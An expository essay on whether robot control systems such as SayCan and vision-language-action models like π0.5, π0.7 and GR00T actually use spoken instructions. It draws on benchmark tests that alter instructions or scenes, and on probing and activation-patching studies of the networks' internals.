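A person who hears "bring me the red cup" knows to go to where the cups are, though the command doesn't mention it. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can supply steps like this. But a model that works only from text has no information about where the robot is or what it can do. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Ahn, Brohan and colleagues give the example of a spilt drink, for which a language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the robot doesn't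 have one.

Their system, SayCan, had a fixed list of 551 skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". For each skill, the language model computed the probability that the description would be the next step in a written answer to the command. A second network, trained on the robot's successes and failures, used the camera image to estimate the chance that the skill would succeed from where the robot was. SayCan multiplied the two probabilities and carried out the skill with the highest product. It then added that step to the written answer and repeated the calculation.

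If the owner speaks while the robot is in the hall, next to a sponge someone left there, the choice might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Next step | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the red cup | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Go to the kitchen | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the bedroom | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

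If the robot used only the language model's scores, it would try to pick up the cup, which it can't reach. The success estimates alone would give it no reason to prefer the kitchen to the bedroom. Multiplying the two sends the robot to the kitchen, where picking up the cup might score 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 and become the best choice.

Multiplying can also lead the robot to choose the wrong object. Suppose the red cup is behind some boxes, so that picking it up scores 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07, while a blue cup in front scores 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The robot then takes the blue cup because it is easier to reach. A person would treat the colour as a requirement and either move the boxes or say she couldn't get the red cup.

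Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a suitable series of steps for 84% of them and carried it out successfully for 74%. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimates of success, SayCan chose suitable steps in the mock kitchen only 67% of the time.

The word "cup" gets its meaning from two sources in this system. In the language model, the meaning comes from text, from which the model learned that people keep cups in kitchens and drink from them. In the skills, it comes from the robot's practice at picking up cups. The only connection between the two is the description "pick up the red cup", which both receive as a string of words. If an engineer had attached that description to the skill for picking up sponges, the language model would still have recommended that skill when someone was thirsty.

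The intermediate form is a numbered list of steps in plain English, which reads like a plan. In the examples that Ahn and colleagues gave the language model to imitate, the robot began its answers with "I would". This wording is weak evidence of intentions, because the model would continue a story about a robot butler in the same style. It matters more that the list controls what the robot does next.

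### From pixels and words to a run of movements

The three earlier designs all keep the command in a form that an engineer can read until a separate program takes over the movement. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) mostly do without this. Kadam and Parsa trace the term to RT-2, which treated robot movements as further tokens for a vision-language model to produce. They write the policy of such a model as

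π(*A*<sub>t</sub> | *I*<sub>t</sub>, *ℓ*<sub>t</sub>, *q*<sub>t</sub>),

the probability of a run of movements *A*<sub>t</sub>, given the camera images *I*<sub>t</sub>, the instruction *ℓ*<sub>t</sub> and the robot's joint positions *q*<sub>t</sub>. Producing a run of movements at once, instead of one at a time, stops small errors from building up. In π0.7, Ai and colleagues use runs of 50 movements, but the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before the network computes a new run from new images. At fifty movements a second, that takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, which is why the gripper can follow a cup that somebody moves.

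A VLA starts as a vision-language model trained on pictures and text from the web. The network cuts each image into small patches and turns each patch, and each piece of the instruction, into a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates each list by adding information from the others, giving some more weight than others. The list for "cup" can take in information from the patches that show the cup, and vice versa. The weights depend on numbers adjusted during training, so no programmer decides which patches matter for "cup".

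A smaller network, the *action expert*, turns the result into movements. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compare how two models connect this network to the words. In π0.5, the vision-language model has about 3 billion parameters and the action expert 300 million. They run side by side, and the action expert can draw on the images and words at each layer. In GR00T N1.7, a VLA from the chip company Nvidia, the vision-language model encodes the images and words first. The 32 layers of a separate action module then alternate between using this encoding and relating the planned movements to each other. By default, only every fourth layer uses the part of the encoding that comes from words.

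Engineers train both action experts by *flow matching*, in which the network learns to turn random numbers into a demonstrated movement a little at a time. Wulff and Cangelosi give the quantity that training tries to make small:

*L*(θ) = E[ ‖ *v*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *t*, *o*) − (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>) ‖² ], where *x*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − *t*)*x*<sub>0</sub> + *t* *x*<sub>1</sub>.

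- *x*<sub>1</sub> is a run of movements from a demonstration, usually by a person operating the robot remotely. With 50 movements of 18 numbers each, it has 900 numbers.
- *x*<sub>0</sub> is a list of the same length made of random numbers, or noise.
- *t* is a number chosen at random between 0 and 1, and *x*<sub>t</sub> is a mixture of noise and demonstration, all noise when *t* is 0 and all demonstration when *t* is 1.
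- *o* is what the vision-language model has computed from the images and the instruction.
- *v*<sub>θ</sub> is the network's guess at the direction from the noise to the demonstration, and θ stands for its trained numbers.
- The correct direction is *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>. The double bars with the square add up the squared errors, and E averages them over many demonstrations, samples of noise and values of *t*.

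If one of the 900 numbers is 0.8 in the demonstration and −0.4 in the noise, then when *t* is 0.25 the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1. The correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the network predicts 1.0, the squared error is 0.04, and training adjusts θ slightly to reduce it. When the robot is working there is no demonstration, so the network starts from fresh noise and repeatedly shifts it in the direction it predicts. π0.7 does this in five steps. If the noise is −0.4 and every prediction is 1.2, each step adds a fifth of that, 0.24, and the number goes through −0.16, 0.08, 0.32 and 0.56 to 0.8.

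Training the network to output the demonstrated number directly would be simpler, but it would fail when there are two good ways to do something. Suppose half the demonstrators reached around the cereal box on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). The guess with the smallest average squared error is 0, which sends the gripper into the box. Flow matching avoids this. Suppose the mixture is 0.4 when *t* is 0.5. It could have come from a demonstration on the right with noise of −0.2, or from one on the left with noise of 1.8. If the noise follows a standard bell curve, the first is about five times as likely, so the best guess points to the right. As *t* increases, one demonstration makes up more of the mixture, and the gripper ends up on one side of the box or the other.

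The formula measures how closely the network's movements match the demonstrator's, and has no term for cups or success. The instruction therefore matters only where it helps the network match those movements. In a kitchen with one cup, a network can predict the movement from the images alone, so reading the word "red" does not reduce its error. In a kitchen with a red cup and a blue one, where demonstrators fetched each equally often, a network that ignores the words will be wrong about half the time. According to Ai and colleagues, when all the demonstrations in a scene show the same behaviour, the trained network tends to ignore the instruction there and repeat that behaviour. For the network to learn to use words, the demonstrations have to include different commands in the same scene.

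### Where a VLA gets "cup", and where its goal might be

A VLA learns to use "cup" from both the web and the demonstrations, and nobody can say exactly how much comes from each. The balance also differs between models. According to Kadam and Parsa, π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of people operating robots, while GR00T N1.7 also learned from 20,000 hours of video filmed from a person's viewpoint. They report that Black and colleagues left out parts of π0.5's training data and found that demonstrations from other robots and places were important for success in new homes. The web data helped mainly with objects missing from the demonstrations, and its effect on overall success wasn't statistically significant. So a VLA may recognise an unusual cup because of captions on the web, but it learns what to do with the cup from demonstrations.

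Much of a VLA's computation is hard to describe in words, but some of these models also produce readable output along the way. π0.5 generates a short text for the next step and computes the movements from it. Its owner might look for a plan in this text, but information can also be lost there. If two cups are in view and the text is "pick up the cup", with the colour left out, the action expert has no information about which cup to take.

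π0.7 adds a picture. A second network, trained to generate images, receives the text for the next step and the current camera views and draws what the cameras should show a few seconds later, such as a gripper closed around the red cup. π0.7 then receives this *subgoal image* together with the words, and gets a new one at least every four seconds. If anything in these robots deserves the name of a goal, this image is a good candidate. It represents a situation that doesn't exist yet, and the network has learned to produce movements that bring such situations about. Like SHRDLU's subgoals, it would keep this role under any other name.

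The prompt also includes labels for how well the robot is doing a task. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on failures as well as successes, labelling each attempt with a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot was making a mistake. When the robot is working, they always set the quality to 5 and the mistakes to "false". The network has therefore learned a difference between doing a task well and doing it badly, which the discussion of rules suggested a mere mechanism might lack. But human annotators decided what counted as a mistake, and the robot doesn't use the label to check its own work, so the labels don't show that it has standards of its own.

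Kopp and Gärdenfors's criterion also requires a robot to keep track of its chosen object when something briefly hides it. Most VLAs would have trouble with that because, as Kadam and Parsa note, they usually receive only the current images. π0.7 can also receive up to six earlier frames, one second apart. In one test, it had to put three mugs on the tray of a coffee machine in turn, and the mugs went back on the table in between. The current image alone wouldn't show which mugs had already been on the tray. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 did at least as well at such tasks as versions of an earlier model trained specially for them.

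### Commands outside the training data

π0.7 came out in April 2026 and is the latest general model in Physical Intelligence's list of releases, which runs to October 2026. Physical Intelligence is the company that makes the π models, and it tested this one in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received between three and six instructions in a row, for example to put things away or clean up a spill. Ai and colleagues counted how many it followed correctly, and say that π0.7 did far better than π0.5 and its successor, π0.6.

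Testing in new rooms doesn't show whether a model can follow unfamiliar commands, so Ai and colleagues also used unusual wording. All three models did well with "pick up the spoon". π0.7 did better than the others when a command described the object only as something for eating soup, or asked for "the fruit on the largest plate", and better still when it had subgoal images. To find the spoon from the first description, some part of the system has to connect spoons with soup. The researchers think the image generator supplies some of this knowledge. If so, the words affect the arm partly through a picture of the gripper holding the right object.

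The researchers also asked the robot to do the opposite of what it had practised. Its training data included clearing tables by putting dishes in a dish bin and rubbish in a rubbish bin. In the test, it had to put seven dishes and utensils in the rubbish bin and five pieces of rubbish in the dish bin, so a robot that followed its habits would score 0 out of 12. π0.7 did much better than the older models. In another test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the training data showed only the reverse. The subgoal images were critical in this test. These results are better evidence that the instruction controls the behaviour than successes with ordinary requests are, because the instructed behaviour differs from the practised one.

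Longer new tasks were harder. Ai and colleagues say in their summary of the work that, when told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot did part of the task after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through steps such as opening the air fryer and picking up the sweet potato. The researchers then used these spoken instructions to train a model that gives the robot the steps automatically. This model did roughly as well as the human coach, without any new demonstrations of the movements.

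It isn't clear how new the task was. After a long search, Ai and colleagues found two of their own recordings in which a robot closed an air fryer, and some relevant data from another laboratory. The task has four scored steps: opening the air fryer, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in, and closing the air fryer. The robot's training therefore included the last step, and picking things up is common in its training. The recordings looked quite different from what the robot did in the test, so it wasn't just replaying them. But a person supplied the order of the steps. The experiment shows that the robot could respond correctly to "open the air fryer" and the other short commands, but it provides much less evidence about whether the robot could respond to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer" by itself.

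Running the network on a different robot gives clearer evidence that it isn't replaying recorded movements. Physical Intelligence had recordings of smaller robots folding laundry, but none of a pair of large industrial arms doing so. Operators of the small robots often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. Under π0.7's control, the large arms came straight down on the cloth, which suits their shape better. With subgoal images, π0.7 folded a T-shirt in 80% of trials. Ten experienced operators who had never folded shirts with these arms succeeded in 80.6%. Unlike a playback machine, this network therefore doesn't tie "fold the shirt" to one sequence of joint positions.

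Ai and colleagues say that success rates are often above 90% for tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They acknowledge that, with so much varied data, they often can't tell whether a task is really new. The company also ran the tests itself, on tasks it chose. The gap between familiar and new tasks grows over a long errand. If an errand consisted of five independent tasks, a robot with a 90% chance at each would complete it 59% of the time, and one with a 70% chance would do so 17% of the time.

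Performance also seems to depend heavily on how a person phrases the request. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, a precise instruction can raise π0.7's chance of completing a task from 5% to 95%, and just telling it to make toast doesn't work. The magazine doesn't say how many trials this is based on. If the figures are roughly right, they are evidence against practical understanding, which requires more than succeeding when the request is worded in the best way.

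Outside comparisons mostly use a fixed set of tasks. Ralls, in *Picturing the outcome may help robots follow instructions*, reports one by a group in Seoul, who tested their own system and several others on a single robot arm. Averaged over four tasks, π0.5 succeeded 76.9% of the time and GR00T N1.6 73.0%. Nvidia's Cosmos Policy was the best system at stacking coloured cubes in any order, but when the instruction set the order of the colours it succeeded only 42.0% of the time, compared with 64.0% for π0.5 and 68.5% for the group's own system. A robot that performs a task well may therefore still be poor at following instructions about how to do it.

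Google DeepMind divides the work between two models, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*. Gemini Robotics ER 2 decides which actions to take, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model can control anything from a tabletop arm to a humanoid. The article repeats the company's description of the models' abilities but gives no success rates, so it adds little to the evidence about new commands.

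General language models have also returned to robot control. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry for a competition in simulated homes, with a controller based on π0.5. Some of the tasks were beyond this controller but could be done by an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The final entry gave 14 tasks to the agent. Such agents can choose among learned skills, as SayCan did, but can also write control code or direct another network that moves the arm. For the cup, the intermediate form might then be a few lines of new code, written after the owner speaks and containing a variable called "red_cup".

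## Tests that change the instruction

A robot that brings the red cup whenever its owner asks for it may be acting on her sentence, or it may be doing what it would do in that kitchen whatever she said. An experimenter can find out which by changing the sentence and leaving the kitchen as it is. If the robot acts on what the sentence means, "bring me the blue cup" should send the gripper to a different cup, while "could you fetch the red mug?" should send it to the same one. This intervention is like those with the mouse and the cheese, except that it changes the words instead of what the actions achieve.

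Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, call changes *nuisance* if the right action stays the same and *counterfactual* if a different one is required. Swapping the two cups without changing the sentence is also counterfactual, because the gripper has to go somewhere new. A robot that fetches the red cup whatever anyone says will pass every nuisance test, so a score averaged over all the changes can make it look much better than it is.

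### High scores without the sentence

Most of these experiments use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks on which the best VLAs succeed more than 95% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with the objects moved very slightly. They altered the tasks to test whether the high scores depended on this similarity. When they replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made nearly the same movement as before. When they removed the bottle of dressing, the gripper closed on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup.

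These are illustrations, without counts of how often each behaviour occurred. The nonsense string is also a weaker test than it looks, because no response to it is correct. A shop assistant whose customers have only ever wanted salad dressing might also reach for it when one mumbles. Picking up soup after a clear request for salad dressing is a clearer failure.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA without instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. On LIBERO, which has four suites of ten tasks, the effect of omitting instructions depended on how the tasks within a suite differed.

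| LIBERO suite | What distinguishes its tasks | Success with instructions | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The arrangement of objects around the target | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | The starting positions | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Long | The scene | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | Only the instruction | 97.4% | 9.8% |

All ten tasks in the Goal suite start from the same scene, so a robot that always did the same task would be right 10% of the time.

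This experiment shows that a robot can do well on most of the tasks without instructions, but a VLA trained with instructions might still use them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore took models trained with instructions and removed the instructions only for the test. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. π0's large drop is hard to interpret, because the model may have needed the words, or an empty instruction may have disrupted a network that rarely or never received one in training.

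Replacing the instruction with an ordinary but uninformative phrase partly avoids this problem. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test that replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A modified version of π0 still succeeded in 96.2% of trials on the Object suite, but in only 5.4% on the Goal suite.

### Asking for something else

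Asking for a different task that is possible in the same scene is more informative, because then there is a right answer. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 such tasks for familiar LIBERO scenes. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the task it had practised in that scene in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%.

Some of these failures could be due to clumsiness with objects the robot had never picked up. To check, Fang and colleagues repeated 15 of the tasks after removing the object that the robot had practised with. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. So in about 30% of trials, the robot had the skill to follow the instruction, but the presence of the usual object prevented it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that real robots behave similarly. When the instruction named a different object in plain view, every policy tested mostly picked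 up the scene's usual target.

In other scenes the instruction matters a great deal. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT through 21,350 simulated episodes. In many of these, they replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible in the same scene. In the Goal suite, the robot did the newly named task 97% of the time. In the Object suite, it did so at most 1% of the time and almost always did the practised task instead. A single network trained on both kinds of scene gave nearly the same results, 98% and 0%. π0.5 also did the named task 97% of the time in the Goal suite, but in the Object suite it did the named task in 28% of episodes, the practised one in 30%, and neither in 42%.

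The 97% figure is evidence that words can determine what a VLA does. But the robot had been trained on all ten of those tasks with their instructions, so each sentence may only have selected one of ten learned behaviours. A robot could do that and still fail to act sensibly on an eleventh sentence made from the same words.

### The right object and its usual place

Changing the instruction can also change the movement without making it correct. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs and recorded where the gripper first closed. They began by swapping the requested object with another and keeping the instruction the same. Five of the models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training. π0.5 usually did the same, but reached the requested object in 42 of 200 episodes.

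Either the scene or the sentence could have sent the gripper to the old place in that result, so Zhang and colleagues kept a scene as it was and asked for a different object in it. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, still went to the usual target. π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to the place where the *newly requested* object had stood during training. It is as if an owner asked for the blue cup on the table in front of the robot, and the robot reached for the shelf where the cup used to be. The new instruction affected the π models' movements, so they would pass a test that checked only for a change.

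Chen and colleagues found much the same in 381 trials of π0.5 with altered scenes or instructions. In 69% of trials, it carried out a movement from its training, either the one it had learned for that scene or one from another task. In 27%, it did what the change required, or nearly did, and in 4% its movements became incoherent.

The robot wasn't simply replaying a recording, though, because the gripper usually followed the target when Chen and colleagues shifted it by ten centimetres. The playback machine could not do this. In nine trials, they swapped two objects and also shifted them. Every time, the gripper followed the object now near the usual place, not the one named in the sentence. The description "it wants whatever is in that spot" would have predicted the robot's behaviour here better than "it wants what she asked for".

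Before using LIBERO-PRO, Chen and colleagues also corrected how it delivers instructions to the models, which is a reason for some caution about its original scores. In their corrected tests, the models still succeeded much less often when the right action changed than when it stayed the same.

### Other wordings and other languages

Rewording an instruction can test a robot's understanding only if the robot needs the instruction to choose its task. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT does as well with gibberish as with English, so its success with a paraphrase there is no evidence that it understood the words. In the Goal suite, Xie and Alanwar found that it did the named task in 97% of episodes after a paraphrase, 74% when they kept only the main words, and 67% when they dropped words at random. With gibberish or no words, it did so in only 10% to 13% of episodes, because it fell back on one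 default task, such as turning on the stove.

A model's score also depends on who writes the paraphrases. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six models on two sets of altered instructions. Cosmos Policy came second on the first set, with 89.1%, and fifth on the other, with 70.5%. GR00T N1.7 came fifth on the first and third on the other. Neither set is a general measure of how well a robot follows reworded instructions.

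In *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), Dong, Han and colleagues translated LIBERO's instructions into nine other languages. OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate fell from 97.1% in English to between 50.8% and 65.3%, and π0.5's fell from 96.9% to between 55.4% and 61.2%. In the Goal suite, their success rates fell from about 98% to between 6% and 17%, close to what a robot that always performed one default task would achieve.

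Failing to follow instructions in Thai is no evidence that a robot doesn't understand English, any more than it would be for a person. Translated instructions are more useful for showing where the words matter. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.6% on the Object suite in French, but this doesn't show that it knows French, since it hardly uses the English instructions either. In Chinese, it scored only 76.0% on the same suite, although Xie and Alanwar found that gibberish in Latin letters didn't hurt its performance. Unfamiliar text can apparently disturb the arm's movements even when the robot doesn't need the text to choose a task. Dong and colleagues also found that the language made a difference mainly at a few steps of each task.

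### A picture that contradicts the sentence

An experimenter can also keep the instruction the same and change what the camera shows. Lin, Du and colleagues (*LA4VLA*, 2026) trained a small VLA on short movements, with instructions such as "lower the object" or "carry it to the left". They then gave it an instruction with the matching image, no image, another image from the same scene, or an image from a movement in the opposite direction. They tested 100 cases in each condition. A robot moving at random would go the right way in about half of them.

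With the matching image, the arm moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases. This fell to 63% with no image, 66% with an unrelated one, and 35% with the opposite one. "Left" means left whatever the camera shows, so a model that had connected the word to the direction should have done much better without the matching image. The 98% score must therefore have depended heavily on the image. But the model didn't follow the image alone, or its score with the opposite image would have been close to zero. Lin and colleagues tested a single small model that they built for the purpose, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

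### Hints for a robot that has failed

An owner may need to tell her robot how to do something as well as what to do. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested such instructions with a simulated arm and four short tasks, such as putting a spoon on a towel. They collected failed attempts and used a vision-language model to write a hint based on each one, for example that the gripper should move further right before closing. The model also wrote a reversed hint, with "left" in place of "right". The robot then tried again from the same starting position with the hint, with the reversed hint, or with just the original instruction and new random noise in its movements.

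If the robot used the hints, the correct ones should have helped most and the reversed ones least. Pooling 390 failures from three general models, Park and colleagues found that the plain retry succeeded in 28.2% of cases, the correct hint in 12.8%, and the reversed hint in 11.8%. The hints also didn't help two models built specifically to follow instructions. Across 294 cases, these models succeeded in 11.2% with the plain retry, 6.8% with the correct hint, and 3.4% with the reversed hint.

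The hints seem to have been good. Park and colleagues checked 50 of them. 44 identified the cause of the failure, and the robot could have carried out all 50. The retry's advantage didn't come only from its new random noise. When the hinted attempts also had new noise, the correct hint succeeded in 10.8% of cases across all five models and the reversed one in 10.5%, against 20.9% for the retry. A bland extra sentence telling the robot to follow the instruction and succeed gave 19.7%, so the added length wasn't the problem. The content of the hints affected the robot, but mostly by lowering its success rate.

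Park and colleagues suspected the training data, because each recording came with only one instruction for the whole task, although the arm approached, gripped, lifted and carried in turn. They kept the recordings and added a sentence for each stretch of movement, about 273,000 in total. To test whether the retrained models responded to hints, they compared the gripper's paths under opposite hints. For example, the path should lie further to the right with the hint "right" than with "left", which would happen about half the time by chance. The paths differed in the expected direction in 53.5% of episodes with the original models, 52.7% with models retrained on the original instructions alone, and 84.4% with models retrained with the added sentences.

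However, the robots' success hardly improved. With the added sentences, the correct hint worked in 12.1% of cases and a plain retry in 14.4%. Hints had worked in only 5.9% of cases for the models retrained without those sentences, so the new training removed most of the harm without making a hint better than another try. Park and colleagues suggest that success on these tasks is a poor measure of whether a robot follows a hint, because it can often do the task from the scene alone and many failures disappear on a second attempt. A robot can also obey a hint and still fail. "Further to the right" doesn't specify a distance, so the gripper can move right and still miss the spoon by stopping two centimetres short or going two centimetres too far.

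They therefore built a benchmark, SIMPLER-IN, in which crucial information appears only in the instruction. In one task, the robot has to pick up a carrot beside a transparent barrier that its camera can't see, and the instruction states which side is open. In the others, it has to grip the carrot by the green or the orange end, or put a spoon on the near or far half of a towel. The retrained models passed over the barrier in every episode where they successfully moved the carrot. When they succeeded at the other tasks, they used the correct end 35% of the time and the correct half 44% of the time, no better than the 50% expected from ignoring the instruction.

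The added training sentences partly explain this. Most mention a direction such as "left" or "down", and few mention one end of an object. The models learned to respond to directions, but this didn't carry over to "by the green end". These results come from one type of simulated arm doing short tasks, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that other robots might behave differently.

### Why the words go unused

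The main explanation is the one that Ai and colleagues also gave, that a network doesn't need the words if each training scene goes with a single task. Lian and colleagues express this as a limit on how much information the movements in the training data can carry about the instruction:

I(*ℓ*; *a* | *v*) ≤ H(*ℓ* | *v*).

Here *ℓ* is the instruction, *a* the action and *v* the image. The left-hand side measures what the action reveals about the instruction beyond what the image already does. The right-hand side is how uncertain someone who saw only the image would be about the instruction. If ten instructions are equally common in a scene, the right-hand side is log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits. If there is only ever one instruction, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side must be zero too.

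When the scene and the sentence both identify the task, a network can rely on either. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this, since some of their models followed the scene and the π models mostly followed the sentence. Lian and colleagues' claim that this overlap prevents a model from learning to depend on the words therefore seems too strong. Chen and colleagues add that each instruction in LIBERO usually goes with one narrow group of movements, so a network that relies on the sentence can learn where to reach without looking for the object.

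There is also some evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. Xie and Alanwar retrained a model on the Goal suite with a coloured square in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each task. The square identified the task as well as the instruction did, so the model no longer needed the instruction. It still did the newly named task in 92% of swapped episodes, against 93% for a model trained without squares. Xie and Alanwar think the model never learned to use the squares because it could already use the words. So whether a network uses the words seems to depend on which source of information it learns to use first, as well as on whether it needs the words.

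Changing the training data gives better evidence about causes than comparing suites does. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different scenes, and trained the model on each demonstration together with its counterpart. On a real arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 out of 40 trials to 35 out of 40, with each model trained on 400 demonstrations. The scenes had to look different enough for the robot to select the right movement. When the researchers mirrored scenes from front to back, the images were too similar, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

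Training on more varied instructions helps less when the model has many of them to learn. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, gave π0.5 many possible tasks in the same layout. Extra training on a single new task raised its success from 0% to 90%, but extra training on many tasks raised it only to 28%. The model may have reached 90% without attending to the words, since it can learn one new task as a new habit. *Language2Drive* (2026) proposes the same cause for driving models that disregard instructions, but says that controlled comparisons of training are still needed.

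Engineers can also strengthen the effect of the words without retraining the network. Fang and colleagues compute one movement with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerate the difference:

*a* = *a*<sub>without</sub> + ω(*a*<sub>with</sub> − *a*<sub>without</sub>).

If a joint target is 0.2 without the instruction and 0.5 with it, setting ω to 2 doubles the difference and gives 0.8. When a separately trained network supplied the movement predicted without the instruction, this method raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%. But the method also exaggerates any mistaken effect of the instruction, such as sending the gripper to where an object used to be. Zhang and colleagues instead strengthened the instruction's influence on how the network processes the image and removed its direct influence on the movement. π0.5 then reached moved objects in 52.6% of trials,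 up from 22.0%.

### What a failure counts against

A robot that picks up the salad dressing when someone asks for the butter lacks practical understanding of that request, however often it has succeeded with others. Many published success rates are weak evidence of practical understanding, because a robot could have achieved them without using the instruction. But the tests that show such failures mostly involve models that researchers trained further on a small set of tasks, so they don't invalidate the results of Ai and colleagues' reversed table-clearing test, which used π0.7, a model with much more varied training.

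The failures also don't show that a mechanism can't understand instructions. Xie and Alanwar's single network carried out the new instruction in 98% of episodes in one kind of scene and 0% in another. It was equally mechanical in both, so being mechanical can't explain the difference. Someone who thinks no machine understands anything needs an argument that also applies to the successes.

If a robot passed all these tests, including ones with sentences and scenes nobody had prepared it for, that would be strong evidence of practical understanding. Searle could still say that the words meant no more to it than the Chinese characters mean to his man with the rulebook. Passing the tests would also not show that the robot experienced anything when it heard the sentence.

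Failure also leaves open whether a robot has semantic understanding, because people sometimes act from habit against an instruction they understand. Someone who has agreed to stop at the shops may drive straight home as usual. She would normally realise her mistake when reminded, whereas the robots in Park and colleagues' experiment did worse with a reminder of what to change than with none. Even so, *Encoded but Not in Control* reports that networks contained information about the requested object when their arms went to the wrong one. We can't tell from the arm's movement alone whether the network failed to identify the object or identified it but didn't use the result.

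## What is found inside the networks that control robots

If the robot reaches for the blue cup when its owner asked for the red one, an engineer can look inside its network for signs that it had identified the red one. She can read every number the network computes, a more complete record than anyone can get from a brain, but it is hard to work out how any of those numbers relate to cups.

One way to look is with a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict a fact from the numbers in one layer of the network. Suppose a layer's state is a list of 4,096 numbers, *x*. The engineer records *x* in many scenes, with and without a cup on the counter, and finds a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, such that

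*w* · *x* + *b*

is positive when the cup is there and negative when it isn't. If this also works in new scenes, the layer contains information about whether there is a cup on the counter. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes probes for each of the 33 hidden layers of the VLA OpenVLA. They try to predict whether one object is on or inside another, whether the gripper has grasped something, and which object the arm should move towards.

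A probe can detect information in a network without showing that the network uses it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained probes on five VLAs to tell apart kinds of instruction, such as correct ones, empty ones and ones that began with "do not". The probes were over 99% accurate. But when the researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. The high accuracy is also limited evidence that the networks represent what instructions mean, because a probe can tell an empty instruction from a full one without any information about the full one's meaning.

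### Copying a state from one run to another

To find out what a network uses, researchers change one of its internal states and see whether the movement changes. In *activation patching*, they copy the state from another run of the same network. Suppose the correct instruction is "put the cup on the left plate". The steps are:

1. Run the network with the correct instruction and save the state of each layer.
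2. Run it on the same images with an altered instruction, "put the cup on the right plate", and measure how far the predicted movement is from the demonstrated one.
3. Run the altered instruction again, but replace the state at one layer with the state saved from the correct run, and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Measure the error again, and repeat the procedure for other layers.

The effect of restoring layer ℓ is

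effect(ℓ) = error with layer ℓ restored − error with the altered instruction.

Suppose the error is 0.10 with the correct instruction and 0.30 with the altered one. If restoring layer 5 reduces the error to 0.15, the effect is −0.15, which removes three quarters of the error that the altered instruction added. If restoring layer 12 reduces the error only to 0.29, the change of wording had little influence through that layer.

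Wulff and Cangelosi applied this method to the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that compute movements. They took 10,000 moments from demonstrations of ten of LIBERO's longer tasks and altered the instructions in five ways:

- replacing a noun or verb with a synonym;
- replacing it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple";
- reversing a direction, such as "right" for "left";
- naming an object that wasn't in the scene;
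- removing the instruction altogether.

Synonyms, more general words and absent objects had fairly weak effects on both models. An empty instruction had a strong effect, and reversed directions had the strongest effect in the early layers. π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to changes of verb than of noun, while GR00T N1.7 was more sensitive to changes of noun.

Using a synonym had only a weak effect, which is desirable because "cup" and "mug" should produce the same movement. But in GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect, so the network may just be making little use of the noun, as several behavioural tests also suggest.

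In GR00T N1.7, the instruction had most of its influence in roughly the first third of the 32 layers, with peaks that followed the layers where information from the vision-language model comes in. In π0.5, the influence was spread over the earliest layers, those around layer 6, and those after layer 12. Wulff and Cangelosi also compared the overall pattern of internal states before and after each alteration. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction had a large effect on the movement but barely changed this pattern, so an engineer who looked only for the biggest differences between internal states would have missed the direction's influence.

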